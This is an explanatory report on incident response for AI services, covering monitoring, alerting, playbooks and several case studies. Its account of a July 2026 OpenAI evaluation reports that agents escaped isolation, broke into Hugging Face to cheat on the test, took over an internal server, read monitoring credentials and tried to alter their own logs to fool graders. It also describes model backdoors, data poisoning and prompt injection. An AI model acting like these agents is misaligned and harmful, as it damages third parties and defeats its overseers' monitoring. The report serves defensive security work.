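# Incident response for AI services: automated playbooks, service-health monitoring and retained response teams

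## What an AI service consists of and who responds when it is attacked

Incident response is the work of detecting an attack on computer systems, limiting the damage, removing the attacker and restoring normal operation. Banks, hospitals and software companies have done this for decades. Companies that run AI models do it too, but they must also protect things specific to AI, most importantly a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. These companies use monitoring to detect problems, software to carry out the first steps of a response automatically, and people, some of whom work for outside firms hired in advance.

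### The parts of an AI service, and what an attacker could gain at each

An AI service is a model together with the servers, data, keys, tools and interfaces through which people or programs use it. Requests enter through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), the address to which other companies' programs send their queries. An attacker with a stolen API key can run the model at someone else's expense and, with enough queries, collect enough answers to train an imitation of it. The interface passes each request to the servers, which hold the model's weights in memory and compute the reply. An intruder on those servers can read prompts and replies as they pass through, change the replies, or copy the weights.

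The serving machines load the model's weights from storage, which usually also holds checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save at intervals during training. If an intruder copies these files, the company cannot recall them the way it can cancel a stolen key. An intruder who can write to the store can also replace the model with an altered one that behaves normally until it receives a trigger phrase.

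Training and evaluation clusters are large groups of machines that a company uses to make and test its models. An intruder could steal unreleased checkpoints from them or use their considerable computing power, and their safeguards may be weaker than the public product's. OpenAI, for example, switches off some production safeguards during security tests so that the results show a model's full ability. Data pipelines are the programs that fetch, convert and store data for these clusters, often from files that strangers uploaded. A malicious file can make a carelessly written pipeline run the attacker's code. Attackers can also use a pipeline for poisoning, which means planting false examples in the data so that a model learns the wrong thing.

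Companies that build on someone else's model often add a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the service searches for passages to put into a prompt. An attacker may want to read these documents or plant one that steers the answers. Many companies also give the model tools, which are functions that let it send mail, run code or query a database. An attacker who can steer the model can use its permissions. The service also depends on its cloud host, the makers of its software libraries and the firm that provides the model. A break-in at one of these suppliers can give an attacker a way into the systems of all its customers.

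### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit software flaws. On 8 July the models, running as agents (acting through software tools over many steps), got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July; OpenAI places the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 production machines that process datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster, took credentials, copied material from some private datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI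 Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The evaluation group METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It detected the attack earlier in the same week that it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, told the company that day and went public on 21 July.

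### Incident, outage or misbehaving model

The standard American guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies. The guide defines a security incident, in wording taken from a federal statute, as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system. The definition, which does not mention intent, also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

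An outage, in which a service stops or slows, is therefore an adverse event, and is a security incident only if someone without authority caused it. The cause can't be determined from the symptom alone. For example, late on 4 July 2026, four days before the events above, an internal server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's research machines became unavailable. Staff investigating the next day found that agents under test had taken administrator-level control of it.

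Models also misbehave without an attacker. A support chatbot that invents a refund policy has a quality fault, which the product team should handle. The distinction is less clear for agents, because their mistakes can affect other people's computers. Models took credentials from Hugging Face without its authorisation, though no human had set out to steal them. Under the statutory wording that is a security incident, whatever the models were trying to do. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional safety or security categories, and is drafting rules on which model behaviours its staff must escalate. A reasonable working test is whether anyone or anything obtained access, or had an effect, that the system's owner had not allowed. If so, the security team should take the case first and leave the question of cause until later.

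The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), provides five domains for sorting incidents once someone has recognised them. CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS.

| Domain | What happens | One of CoSAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone contaminates, steals or alters the data | Fake reviews in a training set make a model favour certain products |
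| Model | Someone copies the model, deceives it or hides a behaviour in it | A secret trigger phrase makes an AI classify harmful content as safe |
| Deployment | Inputs turn a running model against its rules, or an agent acts unexpectedly | Malicious text in a place the assistant reads makes it disclose restricted information |
| Infrastructure | Someone breaks into or overloads the machines and software | A software flaw gives an intruder administrator access to a recommendation system |
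| User interaction | Someone uses a working service to do harm | A criminal has an AI write flawless phishing emails |

The phishing case involves no break-in, but it still counts as an incident under the NIST definition if the provider's acceptable-use policy forbids it, as most do. The domains also overlap more than a table suggests. The agents entered Hugging Face with a malicious dataset, which points to the data domain, but they gained credentials and control of machines. A responder who stuck to the first label would have searched the datasets for poisoned records while the stolen keys still worked. The label helps responders choose the first playbook (the written sequence of response steps for one kind of incident), but they should expect to change the label.

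### The tools, and the team on contract

Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from across a network in one place, compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity, and raises an alert when a combination of entries looks wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes two opposite errors. If the rules are too lax or the logs incomplete, real attacks raise no alert, and staff who have come to depend on alerts do not look for them. The agency considers it more common for the system to take in too much, which produces so many false alarms that worn-out staff miss the real one. For an AI service, CoSAI recommends logging each prompt and reply, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools called, and an identifier that links the records of one session across machines.

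Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software acts on what the SIEM finds. It follows playbooks and can quarantine a machine, block network traffic or revoke a credential without human intervention, which matters when the attacker is automated too. The Australian Signals Directorate insists that SOAR never replaces human responders. It advises organisations without an established SIEM or an experienced security team to delay buying SOAR, because a badly configured system can mistake ordinary use for an attack and cut off customers.

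A service-health dashboard is an internal display of measures such as errors, delay, load and cost. Engineers built these dashboards to see whether a service works, and security staff have not always monitored them. Security staff should monitor them for AI services, because some of the same measures can show signs of an attack. CoSAI lists unusual token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) as a possible sign that someone is scraping the model or trying to exhaust it, and sudden changes in response time as another.

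The status page is the dashboard's public counterpart, where a provider tells users about outages and incidents. It covers much less. Someone could copy a model's weights without slowing any requests, and the page would still show normal service. Attackers can also read the page, so a person should decide what goes on it during an attack.

An incident-response retainer is a contract, signed in advance, under which an outside team must help within agreed times. Nelson and colleagues note that incident handlers may be on staff, on contract or available when needed, and that many organisations combine these, handling basic incidents themselves and calling in others for the rest. In the July case, OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists it did not name. Signing in advance mostly saves time, because the organisation does not have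 to negotiate confidentiality and access to systems while an intruder is still inside.

### One alert, from the first odd number to the first outside call

Suppose a company serves its own model to business customers. At 2:10 a.m., the health dashboard shows traffic leaving one group of serving machines at four times the usual rate, while the number of requests stays flat. Error rates and response times are normal, and the status page shows no problems. An engineer who saw only this might assume a backup was running at the wrong hour.

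The SIEM has also recorded a service account, an identity that belongs to a program, logging in from an unfamiliar address and opening files in weight storage that it had never opened before. None of these events would justify waking anyone on its own, but together they match a rule, so the SIEM raises a high-severity alert. The SOAR platform then runs the matching playbook. It saves copies of the logs, cancels the account's credentials, blocks the address receiving the traffic and pages the on-call analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks. It leaves the serving machines running because the company requires a person to decide whether to cut off paying customers.

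The analyst checks whether anybody scheduled a transfer and finds that nobody did. She calls the incident commander, who has authority over the whole response while it lasts. The commander declares an incident and brings in a machine-learning engineer to work out which checkpoint the files belong to. They take the affected machines out of service, which slows replies, so a short notice about reduced capacity goes up on the status page. Just after three, the commander calls the retained team. The team first asks which systems are involved, which logs exist and how long the company keeps them, what staff have already changed, and who can grant access.

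Any of these handovers can fail. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, AI-based tools at Hugging Face connected several weak signals of the July attack, but the alert was not marked critical and did not immediately page the on-call team. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

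### Who does what inside the company

Incident response involves many people besides the analyst and the commander. Nelson and colleagues include company leadership, which may have to approve steps such as shutting down a critical service, as well as lawyers, press officers, system administrators, human resources, building security and the owners of the affected systems. CoSAI adds machine-learning engineers and data scientists, because an ordinary security analyst may not know what a tampered model looks like. In its sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking a model offline, while the engineers do the technical work and lead the investigation. Communications staff write the public statements, but the legal department is accountable for them.

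NIST has changed its model of incident response. The 2012 edition of its guide described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A separate team worked through the cycle when an incident occurred. Nelson and colleagues think this was realistic when incidents were relatively rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they spread the work across the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. CoSAI applies the same six functions to AI and suggests several of the tasks in the right-hand column.

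| Function | Meaning | Work on an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, policy and responsibilities | Decide who may put new weights into production; sign retainers and supplier contracts |
| Identify | Know the current risks, and keep improving | List models, datasets, prompts and software dependencies; write and revise playbooks |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Encrypt checkpoints; limit who and what can reach them |
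| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Watch service health and logs; triage alerts |
| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Declare and contain it; trace stolen or altered model assets; inform those affected |
| Recover | Restore assets and operations | Reload models from trusted copies; test them before reopening |

Only Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. The other three functions continue whether or not there is an attack. Reviews of past incidents belong to Improvement, a category within Identify, but Nelson and colleagues want responders to share many lessons as soon as they learn them. If recovery takes months, waiting until it ends would leave the same vulnerability open at the company's other sites.

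### How provider and customer divide the duties

In many AI services, one company provides the model and another, its customer, builds a product on it. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, the security of the machines that serve it, and a standard set of guardrails. It makes the customer responsible for prompts and the material that goes into them, filtering in its own application, legal compliance, and detecting incidents.

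The last item makes sense only if it means that each side detects attacks on the parts it runs. A customer cannot see the provider's weight storage, so it could never detect a theft from it, and the provider may know nothing about the customer's retrieval store. Even with this division, many cases involve both sides. When a customer's API key leaks, neither side has all the information. The customer knows which of its programs should be using the key, while the provider knows where the requests are coming from and can switch the key off.

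Nelson and colleagues recommend that the contract specify who passes which information to whom, who may act on the other's behalf, and whether the provider may, for instance, deactivate a service immediately to contain an attack. They also point out that a provider can correlate events across all its customers, and so may notice an attack before any of them does. A breach of the provider also endangers its customers, since providers often hold privileged access to their systems and sensitive data. A company that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines avoids depending on a provider in this way, but must also do the provider's share of the security work.

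## Monitoring service health and telling an attack from a fault

A service-health dashboard can be hard to interpret because a bad update and an intruder can produce the same graph, and a careful thief may not change the graph.

### What to measure

The table lists nine measures that an AI service should record. Nearly every change in them can also have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | What an attack could do to it | An innocent cause of the same change |
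|---|---|---|
| Errors | Rise when someone floods the service or sends malformed inputs to find a flaw | A bad update |
| Delay | Rises when someone sends very long prompts to exhaust the machines | A busy hour |
| Tokens per key | Jump when a thief uses a customer's API key, or collects answers to train an imitation | The customer launched a new product |
| Accelerator load (how busy the chips that run the model are) | Rises without extra requests when an intruder runs jobs on the chips | An engineer's test |
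| Outbound traffic | Rises when someone copies out weights or data | A backup |
| Spending | Rises when someone rents machines with stolen cloud credentials | A team left machines running |
| Model version | Differs from the approved one when someone has replaced the model | A half-finished update |
| Tool calls | Change in kind or order when malicious text steers an agent | A new model uses its tools differently |
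| Refusal rate | Falls when someone has altered the model or got round its safeguards; rises when many people probe it | A new system prompt |

Totals for the whole service hide much of this. Suppose 5,000 customer keys use a million tokens a day each, and a thief pushes one of them to 20 million. The total rises by less than 0.4%, too little to notice, even though that key's use has risen twentyfold. For the same reason, the company should record outbound traffic by destination and tool calls by account.

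Some measures are hard to interpret without others. High accelerator load is normal when there are many requests and suspicious when there are few. Outbound traffic is easiest to judge against the number of replies, because text takes up little space. A million replies of 1,000 tokens each contain roughly 4 gigabytes of text, while the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

The company should check more than the model version's name, since an intruder who replaces the file can keep its name. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file, which changes if any part of the file does. Each server computes the hash when it loads the weights and compares it with a list stored elsewhere. An intruder who controls the server can fake the result, so a second machine should repeat the check from time to time.

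### Which records to keep, and for how long

To reconstruct a break-in, investigators need individual log entries rather than per-minute totals. The entries must show who logged in and with which credential, who opened each file in weight storage, which machine sent how much data where, and who created accounts, changed permissions or installed software. Investigators also need the prompts, replies and tool calls that CoSAI recommends logging. After the July intrusion, OpenAI began setting a common logging minimum for its research systems. It covers identity and access, network activity and the control plane (the software administrators use to create and configure machines).

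The same case shows how far back investigators may have to look. OpenAI's timeline starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the internal package server. That was 90 days before the alert of 19 July. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have traced the activity back to its start.

Intruders also target logs. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message records to fool the automatic graders, though no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Logs should therefore go to a separate store where the machines that produce them can add entries but not change or delete them.

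Prompts are the most expensive records to keep. A service that handles 10 million requests a day, of 2,000 tokens each, produces about 80 gigabytes of text in that time, which is manageable. But agents usually resend their whole working history at every step. At 100,000 tokens per request, the same service would produce about 4 terabytes a day, or 120 terabytes a month.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in their employers' source code, so stored prompts are a target for theft. Strict access rules protect users but slow down investigations. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's privacy controls kept engineers from examining the problematic conversations they needed in order to reproduce a set of bugs, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

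A workable compromise is to keep the time, API key, model version, token count and tools called for every request for about a year. The full text can be kept in encrypted storage for a few weeks, with a log entry each time a staff member opens it. Keeping a hash of each prompt for longer lets investigators check whether a known malicious prompt arrived earlier, although this finds only exact copies.

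### Alerts based on an error budget

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for the share of a service's work that must succeed over a set period, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the company will tolerate. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a service that fails completely uses up its budget in 43.2 minutes.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running large services, explains how to turn this budget into alerts. A simple rule would alert an engineer whenever the error rate over ten minutes reached 0.1%. That rule could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Google recommends using the burn rate instead, which is the actual error rate divided by the permitted one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. In general:

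share of budget used = burn rate × hours elapsed ÷ 720

An hour at 14.4 times the permitted rate uses 2% of the budget (14.4 ÷ 720). Google suggests starting with three thresholds. Crossing either of the two faster ones pages an engineer immediately, and crossing the slowest opens a ticket to be handled on a working day.

| Burn rate | Period | Error rate if the target is 99.9% | Budget used | Response |
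|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 1.44% | 2% | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 0.6% | 5% | Page |
| 1 | 3 days | 0.1% | 10% | Ticket |

If every request fails, the average error rate over the past hour passes 1.44% after about 52 seconds, and the page goes out. Each rule also checks a period one twelfth as long and fires only if errors are still high over that period, so the one-hour alert stops about five minutes after the errors do.

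The method works poorly for services with little traffic, which include many internal AI systems. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the month's budget and pages someone immediately. Google suggests adding artificial requests. An AI service can use prompts with known answers, which also test the quality of the replies. But artificial requests that succeed can hide failures that affect real users. The method can also miss outages when the target is very lax. With a target of 90%, an hour of total failure uses only 1.4% of the budget, so an alert set at 2% an hour never fires.

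### Why these alerts miss a quiet theft

Suppose a service with a 99.9% target handles a million requests a day and may fail 1,000 of them. A thief with a valid credential copies the weights in 500 pieces, and every read succeeds. If the company counts storage reads, it records 500 more successes, and the burn rate falls slightly.

The July intrusion fits this pattern. OpenAI reports that it did not affect the function or availability of its products. The 19 July alert came from a security monitoring tool that detected unusual identity-related calls from accounts tied to the package server. The weak signals that the AI tools connected at Hugging Face also came from security records.

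An error budget also does not suit theft, because it tolerates a small share of failures, and a single successful copy is the whole loss. Alerts for theft have to fire on single events or on slow accumulation. One useful rule fires when an account opens a weights file for the first time. Another totals the data sent to each destination over both a day and a month, since a patient thief can stay below any daily limit. A third uses decoys, such as a fake checkpoint or key that no legitimate program needs. Decoys cause few false alarms, but a thief who already knows which file to take will not touch them. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research systems, along with automatic probes that test whether its controls work.

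### How to decide between a fault and an attack

When something fails and nobody knows why, responders should make the following checks, at the same time if enough people are available.

1. Look for recent changes. List every update, permission change and maintenance job before the first symptom, including gradual ones that started earlier. If undoing a change makes the symptom disappear, a fault is likely. Confirm that the person whose account made the change really made it, because an intruder with a stolen account can change settings too.
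2. Establish the scope. Faults tend to affect everything that shares a software version, a type of hardware or a location. Intruders are limited by what their credentials can reach, so damage confined to the systems that one account can open is suspicious.
3. Read the identity logs. Look for new accounts, new administrator rights, logins from unfamiliar addresses, and programs using credentials that belong to other programs.
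4. Check outbound traffic for new destinations and unusual volumes, going back at least several days before the failure.
5. Tell the right people that the cause is unknown. A security analyst should join the call from the start, and the lawyers and the person who writes the public status page should know that an attack is possible. None of them should announce a cause yet.

The third and fourth checks matter most, since a recent change can coincide with an attack. Before restarting a machine, responders should save its logs and, if they can, a copy of its memory, because a restart erases much of what an investigator would want. Copying prolongs the outage, so one solution is to restart most of the machines and set one or two aside for investigation.

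The investigation also needs a time limit, or an uncertain alert can stay open for days while the activity continues. OpenAI now has a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. If the paged staff cannot conclusively show in that time that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

### OpenAI's package server, 4 and 5 July 2026

OpenAI had several warnings before the server failed. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the package server to exchange messages with other agents, and saw some forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to find which ones a machine accepts. Responders traced it to a security test whose agents were using the server as a message board and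 a route to other machines. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents kept using the server heavily until it became unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI gives two slightly different accounts of what happened next. In its main text, monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July, which responders then investigated. In its table of events, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the server and opened a security incident. In both accounts, the responders found an unauthorised permanent account, plugins that could run commands, and altered settings. They took the server offline that day.

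CyberScoop also reports that the company took the server offline only after it failed, eight days after the alert. The responders on 27 June had correctly identified the source of the activity, which seems to have reassured them. But knowing which test caused a port sweep does not show what access its agents have gained. Checking the identity logs that day could have revealed the administrator accounts, which agents had created the evening before. The failure was partly luck for the defenders, because agents that made fewer requests might have left the server running and kept their access for longer.

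### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites. On 18 November 2025 its network began returning error pages, and staff first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. Cloudflare (2025) attributes the failure to a change in database permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate rows and doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The software that reads the file normally gets about 60 entries, and it failed when the number passed its limit of 200.

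Two things made this look like an attack. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and because engineers were updating its machines gradually, some files were good and others bad. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which Cloudflare calls very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' machines, went down at the same time. This was a coincidence, but it led some staff, who also had recent attacks by a large botnet in mind, to think that someone was attacking both the network and the status page.

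The permission change went live at 11:05 UTC, and the first errors appeared in customer traffic at 11:28. An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31. The team became confident that the file was the cause at 13:37, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare does not say how much of this time it lost because it suspected an attack. Engineers spent part of the time on a storage service that had seemed to be the cause.

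The first check above would have listed the permission change, but someone would still have had to connect a database setting with errors across the whole network. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) observed from outside Cloudflare that the errors pointed to failures in processing requests rather than in network connections. That is weak evidence against a flood, since overloaded servers can return the same errors. Delay can also mislead. It rose during the outage partly because Cloudflare's own debugging tools, which attach extra information to each error, were using so much computing power.

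### Anthropic's degraded answers, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three bugs. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. After a routine change to how the company distributes requests among servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second bug sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, could exclude the most probable next word from the model's options.

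An ordinary dashboard did not show these failures, because the servers still returned replies. If each misrouted request had counted as a failure against a 99.9% target, the 0.8% misrouting rate would have been a burn rate of 8, and the six-hour alert would have paged someone after about four and a half hours. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. Its monitoring had no way to recognise a bad answer, and its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Staff also did not immediately connect a surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's load change. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

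Tampering with a model's weights might also produce strange characters and broken code. That seems unlikely here, because the bug behind the stray characters did not affect Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, which also offer Claude. Altered weights would probably have caused trouble wherever the same files were used. Comparing hashes of the loaded weights would have settled the question faster, but it would not have found the bugs, which were in the software around the model.

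### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages in mid-November 2026 led many people to suspect a coordinated attack. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* lists outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The government and the companies found no evidence that an attack caused any of them or that they were linked.

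Microsoft's outage, which affected its AI assistant Copilot along with email, shows the limits of looking for recent changes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the servers that route traffic to its email service. On 12 November, three ordinary conditions combined to trigger the defect: some servers were down for maintenance, traffic from Teams had moved to the remaining ones, and North American use was at its peak. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the company had begun installing the faulty change in July. Load tests had missed the defect because they used older hardware and different traffic. Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC on 12 November that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic.

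The FAA's failure on 13 November, which stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, looked even more like an attack. Older equipment was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Two days later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, saw no indication of a cyberattack and suspected a router or its installation. Ma (2026) reported in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* that Duffy still left the question open, and the FBI was helping to investigate. The FAA switched off the broadcasting function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones. This step made sense whether the cause was an attack or a fault, and responders can often find a similar step before they know the cause.

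On 30 November, the FAA's contractor L3Harris blamed the ground stop on two incompatible types of router, as WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reported. The next day, the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a bad installation. At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Duffy accused L3Harris of not handing over network logs, and the company replied that officials had been able to read them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). An AI company whose cloud host keeps some of its logs could end up in the same dispute, so its contract with the host should specify how quickly it gets copies.

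Security work can cause outages too. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after staff installed patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Responders should include security patches in their list of recent changes. KSL also reports one real attack that month, a breach of an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available intelligence, but mentions no outage there.

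## Writing automated response playbooks

A SOAR platform can carry out the first response steps before anyone reads the alert, so playbook writers have to decide in advance which steps are safe to run unattended. Most alerts are false, so a step meant for an attack will usually run when there is none.

### How a SOAR platform works

Every playbook run begins with a trigger. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM and SOAR product, the trigger can be an alert, an incident with all the alerts grouped under it, or an entity such as an account or network address. A rule can start the playbook automatically, or an analyst can start it by hand.

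The platform then looks up facts that the alert lacks, a step called enrichment. An alert may contain only a key's identifier and a network address. The platform can check other systems to find out who owns the key, which machines normally use it and whether maintenance is planned. It stores the answers in temporary fields for later steps to use.

The platform then compares these fields with conditions that the author wrote and runs the actions in the matching branch, such as isolating a machine or opening a ticket. In an example from Microsoft, a playbook isolates a compromised machine and blocks the account before the SOC hears of the incident. For riskier actions, the author can add an approval step, in which the platform messages a named person and waits for an answer. The platform should also record each step, its time and its result, so that responders can tell the platform's changes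 from the intruder's and undo them.

The platform acts through connectors, small programs that turn a step into commands for another product, such as a firewall or a cloud host. Microsoft explains that a Sentinel playbook has to log in separately to each resource it uses, including Sentinel itself. A playbook that searches logs, blocks an address and disables a key may therefore need three sets of permissions, and any of them can expire unnoticed. Teams should regularly run their playbooks against test accounts to find such failures before an attack.

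Some companies let an AI agent choose the steps instead of following a fixed playbook, which the next section covers.

### CACAO, a shared format for playbooks

A playbook written for one SOAR product often won't run on another. *SOARCA tool* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, attributes this to the limited use of open standards. However, TNO makes a free SOAR tool that competes on its use of an open standard, CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations).

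*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, dated 27 November 2023, is an OASIS Committee Specification, one stage short of a full standard. It defines a playbook as a JSON text file made up of named fields. Nine fields are required, including the specification version, the creator, the time of the last change and the workflow. The file also lists the agents (people or programs) that carry out commands and the targets (systems) they act on.

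The standard has eight playbook types, and one playbook can belong to several.

| Type | Purpose | Example for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find a known threat | Search storage logs for unapproved accounts that read weights |
| Investigation | Establish what an event affected | List every file that a stolen key opened |
| Mitigation | Limit the harm until a full repair is possible | Block a machine that is copying a checkpoint |
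| Remediation | Return the system to normal | Reload approved weights and reopen the service |
| Notification | Inform people | Warn customers whose API keys have leaked |
| Prevention | Stop an expected attack | Close unused network routes to weight storage |
| Attack | Test the defences | Have a test team try to copy a dummy checkpoint |
| Engagement | Deceive or hinder an attacker | Plant a fake key and watch who uses it |

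A workflow is built from eight types of step. The *start* and *end* steps mark where it begins and ends. An *action* step contains commands, and a *playbook-action* step runs another playbook. A *parallel* step runs several branches at once and waits until all finish. An *if-condition* step chooses between two branches, a *switch-condition* step chooses among several, and a *while-condition* step repeats a branch as long as a condition holds. Companies may define their own playbook and command types, but OASIS does not let them add step types, so a tool that follows the standard can interpret every step.

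The standard has no approval step, so an author has to build one from an action step with a manual command, which is an instruction to a person, and an if-condition that checks the person's answer. The author can also decide what happens if nobody answers, because each action can have a time limit and a separate next step in case of failure. The timeout variable defaults to one minute, which is too short if the person is asleep and has to wake up first.

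Authors can also score a playbook from 0 to 100 for impact, the disruption that running it might cause. OASIS suggests that a purely investigative playbook might score 1, and that one that changes firewalls or quarantines laptops should score higher. A company could require approval for any playbook above a certain score. Because the score is the author's own estimate, the company should rescore any playbook that comes from outside.

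A shared format makes it easier to switch products and to search a large collection of playbooks, for example for every mitigation playbook that restricts access. It also lets companies exchange playbooks after an attack and sign them digitally, so that the recipient can detect changes. OASIS expects that most shared playbooks will need adapting before they can run, because the recipient has different systems and permissions.

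A tool may also support only part of the standard. TNO's SOARCA can check and run CACAO 2.0 playbooks, but according to SOARCA's *Executable playbooks*, it still ran parallel steps one after another, with true parallel execution planned for a later release. OASIS permits this if the outcome is the same, but during containment it may not be. If a playbook cancels ten stolen credentials one at a time and each takes a minute, an intruder can keep using the last one for ten minutes.

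### A worked playbook: a weight-store key on an unknown machine

Suppose a company keeps its model weights in cloud storage. Its serving machines use a key, K, to load the weights when they start, and then hold them in memory. A list names the machines that may use K. Engineers add machines several times a day and the list lags behind, so instead of blocking unlisted machines, the company raises an alert when one uses K. One night an unlisted machine, M, uses K to read weights.

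If the store can send 1.25 gigabytes a second to M, M can copy a 500-gigabyte model in 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. An analyst who has to wake up, log in and read the alert may well need longer.

```
WHEN K reads weights from M, and M is not on K's list:

1  open a case; copy the logs to separate storage
2  look up M's owner, K's owner and planned changes (10 seconds at most)
3  IF a second person approved M before the first read:
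       open a ticket to correct the list; STOP
4  IN PARALLEL: block M from the weight store; page the analyst
5  IF the block failed, or K is in use on another unknown machine:
       disable K
   ELSE:
       ask the analyst whether to disable K
6  phone K's owner
7  copy M's memory and disk, if the company owns M
8  work out which files left and where they went
9  ask the analyst whether to lift the block
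```

| Step | Who acts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the logs | Automatic | It changes nothing in the service, and the intruder may try to delete them |
| 2. Look up owners and changes | Automatic | It only reads data. The time limit matters because each second can cost 1.25 gigabytes |
| 3. Stop if someone approved M | Automatic | A person has already decided. Requiring a second person prevents a thief with one stolen account from approving M |
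| 4. Block M and page the analyst | Automatic | A person would be too slow, and a mistaken block affects one machine and is easy to undo |
| 5. Disable K | Needs approval, with two exceptions | Running servers keep working, but any that restart cannot load the model without a new key |
| 6. Phone K's owner | Manual | A thief who controls the owner's account could answer a chat message |
| 7. Copy M's memory and disk | Manual | The method depends on the machine, and a mistake can destroy evidence |
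| 8. Trace the files | Manual | Someone has to judge what incomplete logs show |
| 9. Lift the block | Needs approval | Lifting it too early lets the thief continue |

If the lookups in step 2 fail or time out, the playbook should still apply the block. The block has no expiry time, because a thief could wait for a temporary block to end. If the analyst does not answer the page within a few minutes, the platform should page someone else.

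The playbook doesn't close the whole store or take the model offline. Those steps affect every customer, and the later section on containment covers who may approve them.

Cloud hosts already use narrow automatic blocks of this kind. When Amazon Web Services (AWS) finds that a customer's key has leaked, it can attach a policy that forbids certain actions, designed to limit fraudulent charges without affecting the customer's existing resources. AWS says it also automatically opens a support case when it notifies a customer of exposed credentials, so a person can follow up.

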